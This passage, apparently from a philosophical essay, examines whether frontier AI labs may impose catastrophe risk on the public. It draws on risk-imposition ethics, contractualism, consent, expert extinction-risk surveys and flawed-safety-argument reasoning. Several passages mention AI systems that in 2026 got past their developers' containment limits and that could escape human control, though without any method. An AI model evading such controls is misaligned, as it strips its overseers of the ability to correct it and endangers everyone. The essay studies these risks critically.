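The simplest way to separate the revolver from the toaster is to set a limit on the size of the risk, but such a limit takes no account of a person's reasons for imposing the risk. Nozick found no principled place to set the limit, but suppose it is a one-in-500,000 chance of death. Firing a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers is far above that, and making toast is far below it. Now suppose a man chooses at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, then spins the cylinder, aims at the stranger and fires. The chance of death is one in 600,000, so by this limit he has violated no right. Most people would still condemn him, because he has no good reason to put the stranger's life at risk.

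It does apply to large risks, such as a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. A lab would also have to consider the combined risk of its models. Häggström warns that if developers treated a 2 per cent chance of extinction as acceptable for each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases. If the chances are independent, the probability of extinction passes 50 per cent at the 35th release.

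Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers thresholds alongside another solution, in which rights against risk aren't absolute but anyone who infringes one owes compensation. Like Nozick's rule of paying afterwards, this can't cover extinction. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* offers a stricter principle for such cases, under which it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that no one could realistically repair. A lab could repair the damage if its model shut down a hospital's computers for a day, but not if the model disabled much of the internet. The principle gives the right result for a reckless lab, but it seems too strict as a general rule, because it would also make it wrong to build a sound dam above a town, however unlikely the dam was to burst.

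George Fletcher, a legal theorist, looked instead at who imposes risks on whom. In 1972 he proposed that an injurer owes compensation if he exposed the victim to a greater danger, or a different kind of danger, than the victim imposed on him. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, so neither can complain of the danger itself. A pilot endangers the farmer below, but the farmer poses no comparable danger to the pilot. By this test, the labs have little complaint against one another, since each exposes the others' staff to similar dangers, but a shopkeeper in Nairobi has a strong one. Her complaint holds even though a lab's executives would die in a catastrophe too, because she does nothing to endanger them.

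Reciprocity can't be the whole test either. An ambulance driver does nothing wrong by imposing a risk on pedestrians who will never drive an ambulance. Two neighbours who fire rifles across each other's gardens ought to stop, even though the risks they impose are equal. Fletcher was also writing about who should pay for injuries, and a pilot may still fly even if he would owe the farmer compensation after a crash. Because frontier labs impose risks on the public that the public doesn't impose on them, the public has some claim on the labs, but not necessarily a claim that they stop development.

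### A fair system that benefits the person exposed

Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and that this right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, an ambulance driver can tell a pedestrian who complains about the risk that the pedestrian may need an ambulance some day. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson 2025) draws on Hansson's demand that we treat each person exposed to a risk as a sovereign individual and explain why it is acceptable to expose that person.

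A lab therefore can't justify the risk to one person by adding up what everybody else would gain. Utilitarians, who think we should do whatever produces the most total well-being, allow this. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that, under their theory, a large enough advantage to one person can justify any disadvantage to another. The theory also makes no moral distinction between taking a serious risk yourself and imposing the same risk on someone else for the same purpose.

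Driving mostly passes Hansson's test. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or roughly one person in 8,500, which is a large risk by most standards. But traffic law binds every driver, and even people who never drive depend on ambulances and deliveries. Frontier development doesn't pass yet, because under the White House accord the companies police themselves, and most of the rules that would make the system fair are missing.

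The benefits are also uneven. A patient whose disease a future model might cure has much to gain. A healthy translator who would lose her job to the same model faces the same chance of dying in a catastrophe, and may be worse off even without one. Binding safety rules and a guaranteed share of the gains could change the result of Hansson's test, so the test supports conditions on frontier development more readily than a permanent ban.

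Whether a lab wrongs people by exposing them to a risk depends largely on what counts as the system. A lab could describe its work as part of technological progress, which has made nearly everyone better off, while a critic could say that a single training run does little for the translator. The narrower description seems fairer when society can have the wider system without the dangerous part. The usefulness of roads doesn't excuse drunk driving, because we can have roads without it. A lab would have to show that the benefits it promises require this training run at this speed.

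Whether a risk is justified also depends on the kind of benefit it brings. Knutsson compares two drivers who take slightly more risk than usual with pedestrians' lives, one to get an injured person to hospital in time to prevent chronic pain, the other only to intensify somebody's pleasure. Taking the risk seems right in the first case and unjustifiable in the second. He adds that imposing a risk is worse when the person who decides to impose it also benefits. A lab that wants to speed up malaria research therefore has a better justification for imposing risk than one that wants to make funnier videos. But the same general-purpose model may do both, and the lab's investors profit from both uses.

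Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that people who impose risks also have rights, and proposes principles meant to respect both them and the people they put at risk. This is a useful correction, since a ban on all risk would leave nobody free to act. But a company that must postpone a training run loses much less freedom than a person who is forbidden to leave the house.

### Justifying a risk before or after the event

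T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is the most developed theory of what we can justify to each person. In his theory, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may reject a principle only on their own behalf, and many people's small complaints cannot together outweigh one person's large complaint. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's complaint is far greater than any one of theirs, so killing him is wrong.

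Contractualism is harder to apply when nobody knows who will be harmed. Some contractualists assess people's complaints before the event (ex ante), when each person faces only a chance of harm, while others assess them afterwards (ex post), when somebody has died.

In Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) values full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0, which makes the safe vaccine worth 8 to each child and the risky one 9.99. Someone who cared only about one child, whichever child it was, would choose the risky vaccine, so Frick recommends it. But about 1,000 children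 will die if the risky vaccine is used, and each of them has a stronger complaint than any child would have about a paralysed leg. Contractualists who judge by the outcome therefore choose the safe vaccine. Scanlon originally agreed with them, but he later changed his position and credited Frick's argument.

The same disagreement would arise over AI. Suppose a new model would make life slightly more convenient for everyone, but criminals would use it in ways that give each of eight billion people an independent one-in-100-million chance of death. Before the event, each person's complaint is tiny, worth 10 cents if we value a life at $10 million, and the convenience could easily be worth more. But we should expect 80 deaths, and it's practically certain that somebody will die. That person would lose their life, while nobody else would lose more than a slight convenience if the lab held the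 model back. So the lab may release the model if we judge by each person's prospects before the event, but not if we judge by the outcome.

Extinction is different because everyone faces the same event. Suppose the model has a one-in-100-million chance of killing all eight billion people together. The expected number of deaths is again 80, and each person's complaint before the event is again worth 10 cents, but there is a 99.999999 per cent chance that nobody dies. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when it's nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it, and notes that even contractualists who judge by the outcome might discount a harm that isn't foreseeable. So the two groups may agree about extinction even though they disagree about the criminals. If the chance were 1 per cent, each person would have a serious complaint on either approach, and a slight convenience couldn't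 outweigh it.

Under contractualism, different people's complaints can't be added together. This has the odd consequence that a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is no harder to justify to each of them than a 1 per cent chance of killing the four people in the taxi. Anyone who thinks the number of victims makes extinction worse needs a reason from outside the theory. A lab could also answer every complaint by showing that each person stands to gain more than they risk.

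Rüger thinks judging before the event makes too much depend on ignorance. In his example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must let him fire either at the one weak box, which kills the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, which permanently disfigures the people inside. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a one-in-26 chance of death, and on the values Rüger assigns to the outcomes, firing at the weak box has the higher expected value for each of them (9.62 against 9.52). Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make it acceptable to let Zeta die. This is a good objection when a risk will kill some people and spare others, as in the case of the criminals. It has little force for extinction, because extinction would kill everyone.

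Hansson gives a related reason not to neglect victims whom nobody can identify. In his example, five of 1,000 people exposed to one chemical develop an otherwise very rare liver cancer, so doctors know whom it harmed. Another chemical raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, and nobody can tell which five it caused. The suffering seems equal, so it is hard to defend giving the leukaemia patients less protection. If criminals used a model to commit slightly more fraud, the additional victims would be like the five additional leukaemia patients, and the lab couldn't dismiss them just because nobody could identify them.

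Endörfer objects that judging risks before the event implies too little compensation for those who are harmed. In his example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who gets no benefit from air travel, loses an arm when debris falls from a passing plane. Ten million people are in Jeb's position, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so about ten injuries are foreseeable. If Jeb can complain only about the chance of injury, we owe him compensation only for that chance, which is one dollar if an arm is worth $1 million. Endörfer finds this callous, and argues that contractualists who judge by the outcome can explain why we owe Jeb compensation for the arm without concluding that flying must be banned.

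Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* counts both the harms people eventually suffer and the risks they live under. This seems the most sensible approach to frontier development. People hurt by an escaped system would have a complaint about their injuries, and everyone would have a complaint about the shared risk of extinction, even if extinction never happened.

### Consent from eight billion people

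The taxi driver can avoid these calculations by asking his passengers for their consent. Medicine strictly requires doctors to ask. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on human beings, made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. The rule works because patients who refuse can stay out of a trial while the doctors continue with others. But nobody can opt out of a training run that risks extinction, so the same rule would give everyone who refused a veto. If only one person in a million refused, about 8,200 people could each block the run.

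Häggström largely accepts Hansson's argument that informed consent can't be extended to large engineering projects. Giving everyone a veto would block nearly every such project, while anything weaker "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" and so isn't informed consent. Hansson also objects that developers often can't say exactly whom a project will affect, and that people who may only accept or reject a finished plan have no part in designing the alternatives. Identifying the people at risk is easy when the risk is extinction, but Hansson's objection to finished plans applies fully to AI, because a public that could only say yes or no to frontier development couldn't ask for a slower version or one with outside inspectors.

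Häggström thinks the closest analogy in the literature may be geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate on a vast scale, and cites a 2016 article on consent to it by the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong. A country that sprayed particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet couldn't spare people who refused from the effects, but few would conclude that it may spray without consulting anyone. Häggström likewise drops the demand for individual consent to AI but still asks for democratic consent.

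Others appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if asked. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes that everyone alive today would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, since we accept such risks every day for lesser pleasures. He may be right about many people. But nobody can promise immortality, and the real options include waiting for a safer system. An 85-year-old might take the gamble today, while a 20-year-old would have good reason to wait, so people would not all give the same answer.

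Hypothetical consent is also a poor substitute for asking people who can answer. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient, assuming the patient would agree, because the patient can't speak and may die before waking up. But the taxi driver can't jump the bridge just because he assumes his passengers would enjoy it, since he can ask them. Most adults, like the passengers, can be asked whether they accept a risk.

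Children cannot consent to the risks of frontier AI development. Roughly two billion people are under 15, and they have the most years to lose. Parents may accept a risky treatment for a sick child because it is meant to help the child, but they could hardly accept a similar risk to the child for the benefit of a company's shareholders.

People not yet born are a harder case. Decker concedes that the people who would come to exist in a world without advanced AI would refuse the gamble, but he doubts that it makes sense to imagine offering it to them. Delaying conception slightly produces a different person, so almost any policy changes who will exist. We would then have to offer the gamble to everyone who might ever have lived, which he regards as utilitarianism. He prefers to consider what people alive now want.

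This is a fair objection to counting merely possible people as having refused. The objection is a weaker defense for a lab if its systems do lasting damage but leave survivors. Contractualists consider the standpoints people may occupy and don't need to know who those people will be. Whoever is alive in 2100 will have reasons to object to inheriting computer networks that nobody controls, even if a different policy would have produced different people. Extinction would leave nobody to occupy that standpoint, so although contractualists can explain how risking extinction wrongs the people alive today, they struggle to explain why the loss of all later generations would make it worse.

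### The objection that everyone imposes risks

Decker also argues that people who object to the labs on principle are hypocrites if they drive to work. They may run somebody over on the way or give a colleague the flu, he says, so the risk of killing other people can't by itself settle whether an act is wrong. He thinks that once they argue about how large the risk is, they have accepted consequentialism, the view that only results determine whether an act is right.

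Everyone imposes risks on others, but Hansson, Fletcher and the contractualists all allow for that. They can permit ordinary driving and condemn drunk driving without adding up everybody's gains and losses. A contractualist who compares your 1 per cent chance of death with your own expected gain uses numbers, but only to decide whether the risk is justifiable to you.

Some critics think this defence fails because a theory that takes each person's complaint seriously must either forbid nearly all activity or let small benefits to many people outweigh a serious risk to one. This is a real problem in the case of flying, which injures a few people like Jeb for the convenience of millions. It is less serious in the case of extinction, where everyone bears the same risk and no minority suffers for the rest.

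People who say that a lab must not endanger the healthy, even to cure the sick, usually assume that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. That assumption can be challenged. If it is false, people who demand a pause are accountable for the deaths that the pause allows, just as a lab is accountable for the danger it creates.

Mogensen and MacAskill (2021), in *The paralysis argument*, try to show that the distinction has absurd consequences. Everyday actions have large effects that nobody can foresee. A drive to the shops slightly alters the traffic, which can change when other people conceive, and so who lives and dies for centuries. The trip will probably cause many deaths and prevent many others. If causing deaths counts for more than preventing them, the trip is wrong, and so is almost anything else we might do. People who accept the usual constraints on doing harm should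 therefore do as little as possible.

The argument is less useful to the labs than it looks. A driver has no more reason to expect those distant deaths if they go to the shops than if they stay at home, while a developer that suspects its system could escape control has evidence of a particular danger. Mogensen and MacAskill also suggest responding to the argument by accepting a very demanding duty to do good over the long term, and anyone who accepted that duty would probably care a great deal about preventing extinction. Still, if the distinction between doing and allowing harm fails, the labs' critics can no longer treat slowing down as the innocent choice, and have to compare the lives that AI endangers with the lives it might save by arriving sooner.

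## How much an uncertain chance of catastrophe should count

Comparing the lives that AI endangers with the lives it might save requires some idea of how likely a catastrophe is. No such catastrophe has happened, so the only estimates come from the judgment of experts, who disagree enormously.

### What AI researchers believe

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 10 per cent replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. The group asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and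 severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. When the group combined three versions of the question, 26 per cent of respondents put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

The 10 per cent figure also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, so it isn't the typical researcher's estimate of the chance that everyone dies. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to reply to the survey, and researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made its methods look weaker than they are. But the wording of a question clearly makes a large difference. Respondents thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and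 more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the even chance of automating every occupation at 2098. The definitions differ somewhat, but it's hard to see why that should add 56 years.

Survey estimates depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the 2023 round of the survey with the audience at an event at Harvard. The researchers' median estimate was 5 per cent, while the median audience member, answering a similar question, chose the range from 40 to 60 per cent. People who attend an event about existential risk are presumably more worried about it than most.

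Some frightening figures concern disasters much smaller than extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a study by MIT researchers in which a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. The result is a good reason to worry about the next few years, but it provides almost no evidence about the chance of extinction.

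Individual estimates of the risk range from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientists Yann LeCun at below 0.01 per cent and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 per cent, with Amodei between 10 and 25 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In September 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. The same month, Hinton called a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five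 Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives no overall probability of catastrophe. Its contributors, writing before the summer's break-ins, thought that the AI systems of early 2026 lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently but were gaining some of them.

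Part of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many know little about basic AI safety concepts. This is a reason to give less weight to confident dismissals from people who have never studied the problem. But people who do study it often started because they were already worried, so their estimates of the risk may be too high.

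### Whether policy should rely on such guesses

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. They call these estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" because they rest on personal judgment. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of crashing from the records of similar drivers, but nothing similar to an AI takeover has happened. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact without having seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or whether people will keep control of it.

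Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but the median AI expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. We can't tell whom to believe from a good record on other questions. Suppose Ann always reports the true probability of an event, and Ben does the same except that he never goes below 1 per cent. Ben would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under one standard scoring rule, we would need about a hundred million forecasts to be confident of seeing Ann outscore him.

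They add that a government owes an explanation to the people it restricts, and that it shouldn't limit their freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think a hunch about extinction is such a belief.

All this is a strong case against treating 10 per cent as a measurement, but a much weaker one for letting labs carry on, because labs and governments have to choose something. Critics often reply that ignoring a number amounts to using zero, which is nearly right. The taxi driver who jumps the bridge without knowing the odds needn't believe that the jump is perfectly safe, but five minutes is about one four-millionth of 40 years, so the jump makes sense for his passengers only if the chance of death is below one in four million. Similarly, a lab that trains a more capable system assumes that the danger is small enough for the benefits to outweigh it, whether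 or not anyone has written down a figure.

Price (2023) makes the general point in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that people who manage risks often have to work with rough and contested judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. Unreliable forecasts don't favour either side. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI Snake Oil (since renamed) points out that someone who distrusts all the forecasts can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

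Rough judgments can also be much better than nothing. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the chance at about one in 100. Two shuttles were lost in 135 missions, or about one in 68, so the engineers were far closer. But they had worked on the shuttle, and nobody can yet work on a superintelligence. Present AI systems are a poor substitute. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably suggest a very low chance of extinction, but only for the technology we have now.

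Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using the forecasts in public policy, and accept that they may help companies decide. So a lab whose own chief executive thinks the danger is large can't rely much on their argument. If Amodei believes there is even a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, he can't dismiss the figure as someone else's guess when somebody asks him to justify the next training run.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the high estimates of the risk. Many of them assume that AI will improve itself until it is far more capable than people, but Thorstad argues that such growth usually slows down, because good ideas become harder to find and some part of the process always holds back the rest. METR found that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as a year ago, which is evidence against him in the short run, but progress could still slow later. His argument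 is a good reason to doubt that catastrophe is nearly certain, but we would have to be extremely confident in it to lower the chance to one in a million.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests reporting ignorance separately from probability. If you have seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank, then at least one and at most four of its six faces have a star. Lohn calls the 1/6 your Belief in rolling a star and the 4/6 its Plausibility. The difference between them comes from the three unseen faces.

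A single estimate of the chance of extinction from AI does not show how much evidence lies behind it. Two experts might both say 25 per cent. The first has plenty of evidence, a quarter of it pointing to extinction and the rest to safety. The second is 99.6 per cent ignorant, with 0.1 per cent of certainty on the side of extinction and 0.3 per cent on the side of safety, which gives the same ratio. The second expert has far more to gain from investigating before anyone builds the system. Since most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance, Lohn's distinction supports demands for testing and outside inspection more clearly than it supports a ban.

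### Multiplying a small chance by a vast loss

Suppose a new system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which Häggström considers an awful lot for a single product. A company proposing a product that was sure to kill 8,000 people would need an extraordinary justification. In terms of expected value, the new system is equally bad, even though it would almost certainly kill nobody.

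Bengio and his colleagues similarly write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that people tend to dismiss an unlikely event as unrealistic, although it can be just as worrying as a likely one if the consequences are much worse. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity, though even a risk that low would mean 800 expected deaths.

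The numbers become far larger if we count people who would otherwise have lived in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10^16 people, or ten million billion, could still live on Earth. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than everyone alive today. Bostrom also gives much higher estimates that assume people will settle other galaxies or live as computer simulations. Häggström notes that on some of these, even a 10^-30 chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of trillions of lives. The chance that crossing the street sets off a global disaster is probably greater than 10^-30, so anyone who took the calculation literally would have to avoid most ordinary activities.

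Thorstad has shown that high estimates of extinction risk are hard to reconcile with vast estimates of the future population. If humanity faced a 20 per cent chance of extinction in every century, it would survive only four more centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk would add just one century to that average. To expect anywhere near Bostrom's 10^16 people, we have to assume that the risk is high now but will soon fall almost to zero and stay there. That may happen, but it needs a separate argument. The case for restraint doesn't depend on that assumption, and Häggström himself now regards future generations as an impractical detour when everyone alive is at risk.

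Philosophers disagree about whether we should multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to create a huge number of happy lives in return. You are almost sure he is lying. But however small a chance you give him of telling the truth, he can promise enough lives to make the expected value of handing over the wallet enormous.

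Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a great enough good can be better than a modest good for certain. A 99.9 per cent chance of saving a million lives looks better than saving one life for certain. If we are always willing to accept a slightly lower chance in exchange for vastly more lives, a long series of such trades will take us to a minuscule chance of saving an astronomical number. To avoid that conclusion, we have to say either that at some point no number of extra lives could make up for a slight fall in probability, or that a series of improvements can leave us worse off, and both claims seem strange.

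Bradley Monton thinks we should reject the conclusion anyway. He would treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, because people who always maximise expected value can end up giving away everything they have for prospects that almost certainly come to nothing. But it is hard to decide what counts as sufficiently small. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day.

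If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, the dispute over whether to ignore tiny probabilities hardly matters. One per cent is a hundred times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, which is itself very high, and it means 80 million expected deaths among people alive today. Price also thinks Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to the current debate, because the claimed chances of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

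The problem of tiny probabilities can return when we consider what a particular measure would achieve. Even if the total danger is 10 per cent, a short delay at one company might reduce that probability by only 1 in 100,000. Buffon's rule would ignore that reduction, but a thousand such measures would together reduce the danger by one percentage point, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them one at a time. A lab would make the same mistake if it divided a dangerous programme into thousands of small steps and ignored the danger of each.

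### Accepting 2 per cent more than once

Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, introduced the term "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of February 2023. He defined it as the highest chance of existential catastrophe a person would accept in order for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2 per cent. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from AI.

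Aaronson meant the 2 per cent as the risk he would accept, but many readers took it for a forecast. He clarified this about two weeks later in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he also forecast a 2 per cent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He gave a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity, and therefore favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

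His comparison makes sense if the only alternative is never to build advanced AI. A slower approach that kept most of the chance of rescue and removed some of the danger would be better even by his own standard. People may decide how much risk to take with their own lives, but a 2 per cent risk of death for eight billion people means 160 million expected deaths, nearly all among people who have not agreed to that risk.

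A tolerance of 2 per cent can't apply to each new model separately because, as Häggström warns, the danger accumulates. If each release carries an independent chance p of extinction, the chance of surviving n releases is (1 − p)^n, which is about 49 per cent for 35 releases at 2 per cent each. To keep the total risk from 35 releases to 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would also have to share the 2 per cent rather than each have their own.

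The calculation assumes that the dangers are independent, which they probably aren't. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the current method of building AI has a flaw that will make the first powerful model kill everyone, and that otherwise every model is safe. The first release still carries a 2 per cent risk, but the chance of surviving all 35 releases is 98 per cent.

The truth probably lies somewhere in between. Suppose it's equally likely that every release is perfectly safe or that each has a 4 per cent chance of killing everyone, and nobody knows which. The first release again carries a 2 per cent risk. The chance of surviving 35 releases is about 62 per cent, and if we did survive them, we could reasonably put the danger of the next one below 1 per cent, because each success would be evidence that the releases were safe.

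That reassurance depends on the later models resembling the earlier ones. We can infer little from surviving 35 chatbots about a system that can do things no chatbot could. If the danger rises with ability, Häggström's figure could be too optimistic. It could also be too pessimistic, since developers learn from each model and many releases are small updates that add little danger. But his warning doesn't depend on the figure being exactly 49 per cent. Someone who sets a limit on the total danger has to count the whole series, including models that a lab trains and never releases.

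### When the safety argument may be wrong

A lab could answer all this with a careful argument that its next system is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why even an excellent argument can't by itself establish a very low probability. If scientists calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, they mean that it has this chance provided their argument is sound. The probability of the disaster, P(X), also depends on what happens if it isn't:

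P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(X | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 per cent. Multiplying these gives one in 100,000, and adding the scientists' original estimate of one in a billion barely changes it. The overall chance of disaster is about 10,000 times what the scientists calculated. With eight billion lives at stake, the expected number of deaths rises from 8 to about 80,000.

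A 0.1 per cent chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many mistakes never lead to a retraction. They distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model of the particular case and in the calculations. A gap in the theory led Lord Kelvin to put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody in his day knew about radioactive heating. A calculation error led NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

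Their most worrying example comes from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1954 its designers expected the Castle Bravo test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers were some of the best physicists in the world, and they knew that a mistake could kill people.

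In the 1940s, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose, and found that the reaction should die out. Their report still recommended further work because of "the complexity of the argument" and the lack of good experiments. Häggström finds it disturbing that the first test went ahead in July 1945 while such doubts remained. The report is dated 1946, so it doesn't show exactly what the physicists told their superiors before the test. But if they had doubts a year after a successful explosion, they can hardly have had fewer before it.

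Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. With roughly 2.3 billion people then alive, this Faust parameter allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. The calculation could hardly have shown that the danger was so low. If there was a 0.1 per cent chance that it was seriously flawed, the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw had to be below 0.3 per cent to meet Compton's limit, and nobody could establish that. The people who decided to go ahead did not know, as we now do, that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited.

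The same problem came up with particle colliders. Some people feared that the RHIC collider in New York might create a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the danger below two in a billion for each year of operation, partly because cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in space without destroying the stars. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated danger.

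The collider had in fact run for five years on a flawed argument when the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe it if it had been destroyed. Luckily, correcting for this gave an even lower estimate of the risk, less than one in a trillion per year. The fact that no earlier AI model has caused extinction is poor evidence of safety for the same reason, though smaller accidents are more informative because people survive to study them.

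Physicists gave several arguments that black holes made by CERN's Large Hadron Collider wouldn't be dangerous, and these didn't all depend on the same assumptions. Black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge that would let ordinary matter stop those made by cosmic rays, so the Earth's survival would be good evidence of safety. If that argument failed too, fast-growing black holes, if possible, would already have made dense stars collapse. This is much better than one long chain of reasoning, because a mistake in one argument doesn't invalidate the others. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10^-40. The arguments can't support that figure, because nobody can be that sure of not having made a mistake.

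Critics worry that this reasoning might also imply that we should never drop a pencil, since we can't completely rule out that doing so will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way in which dropping a pencil could do this, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. They don't cancel out for AI, because in the break-ins of 2026 systems got past their developers' limits, which is one step in the most common account of how a catastrophe would happen.

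Those break-ins also show that arguments about containing AI fail much more often than one time in a thousand. Suppose a lab calculates that a new system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then about one in 1,000, or eight million expected deaths. The lab can fairly challenge the 1 per cent figure. Containment failed at several companies in 2026 and no catastrophe followed, so the danger after a failure seems to be low for models of that ability. It would be reckless to assume the same of much more capable ones.

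The correction also lowers the estimates of people who are sure that AI will kill everyone. If Yampolskiy's 99.9 per cent comes from an argument with a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and the danger would be 20 per cent if it were flawed, the total falls to about 92 per cent. An estimate in the middle, such as 10 per cent, may hardly change. Doubts about our own reasoning make extreme confidence hard to justify in either direction, including the confidence a lab needs to call the danger negligible.

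### A danger that depends on the people building AI

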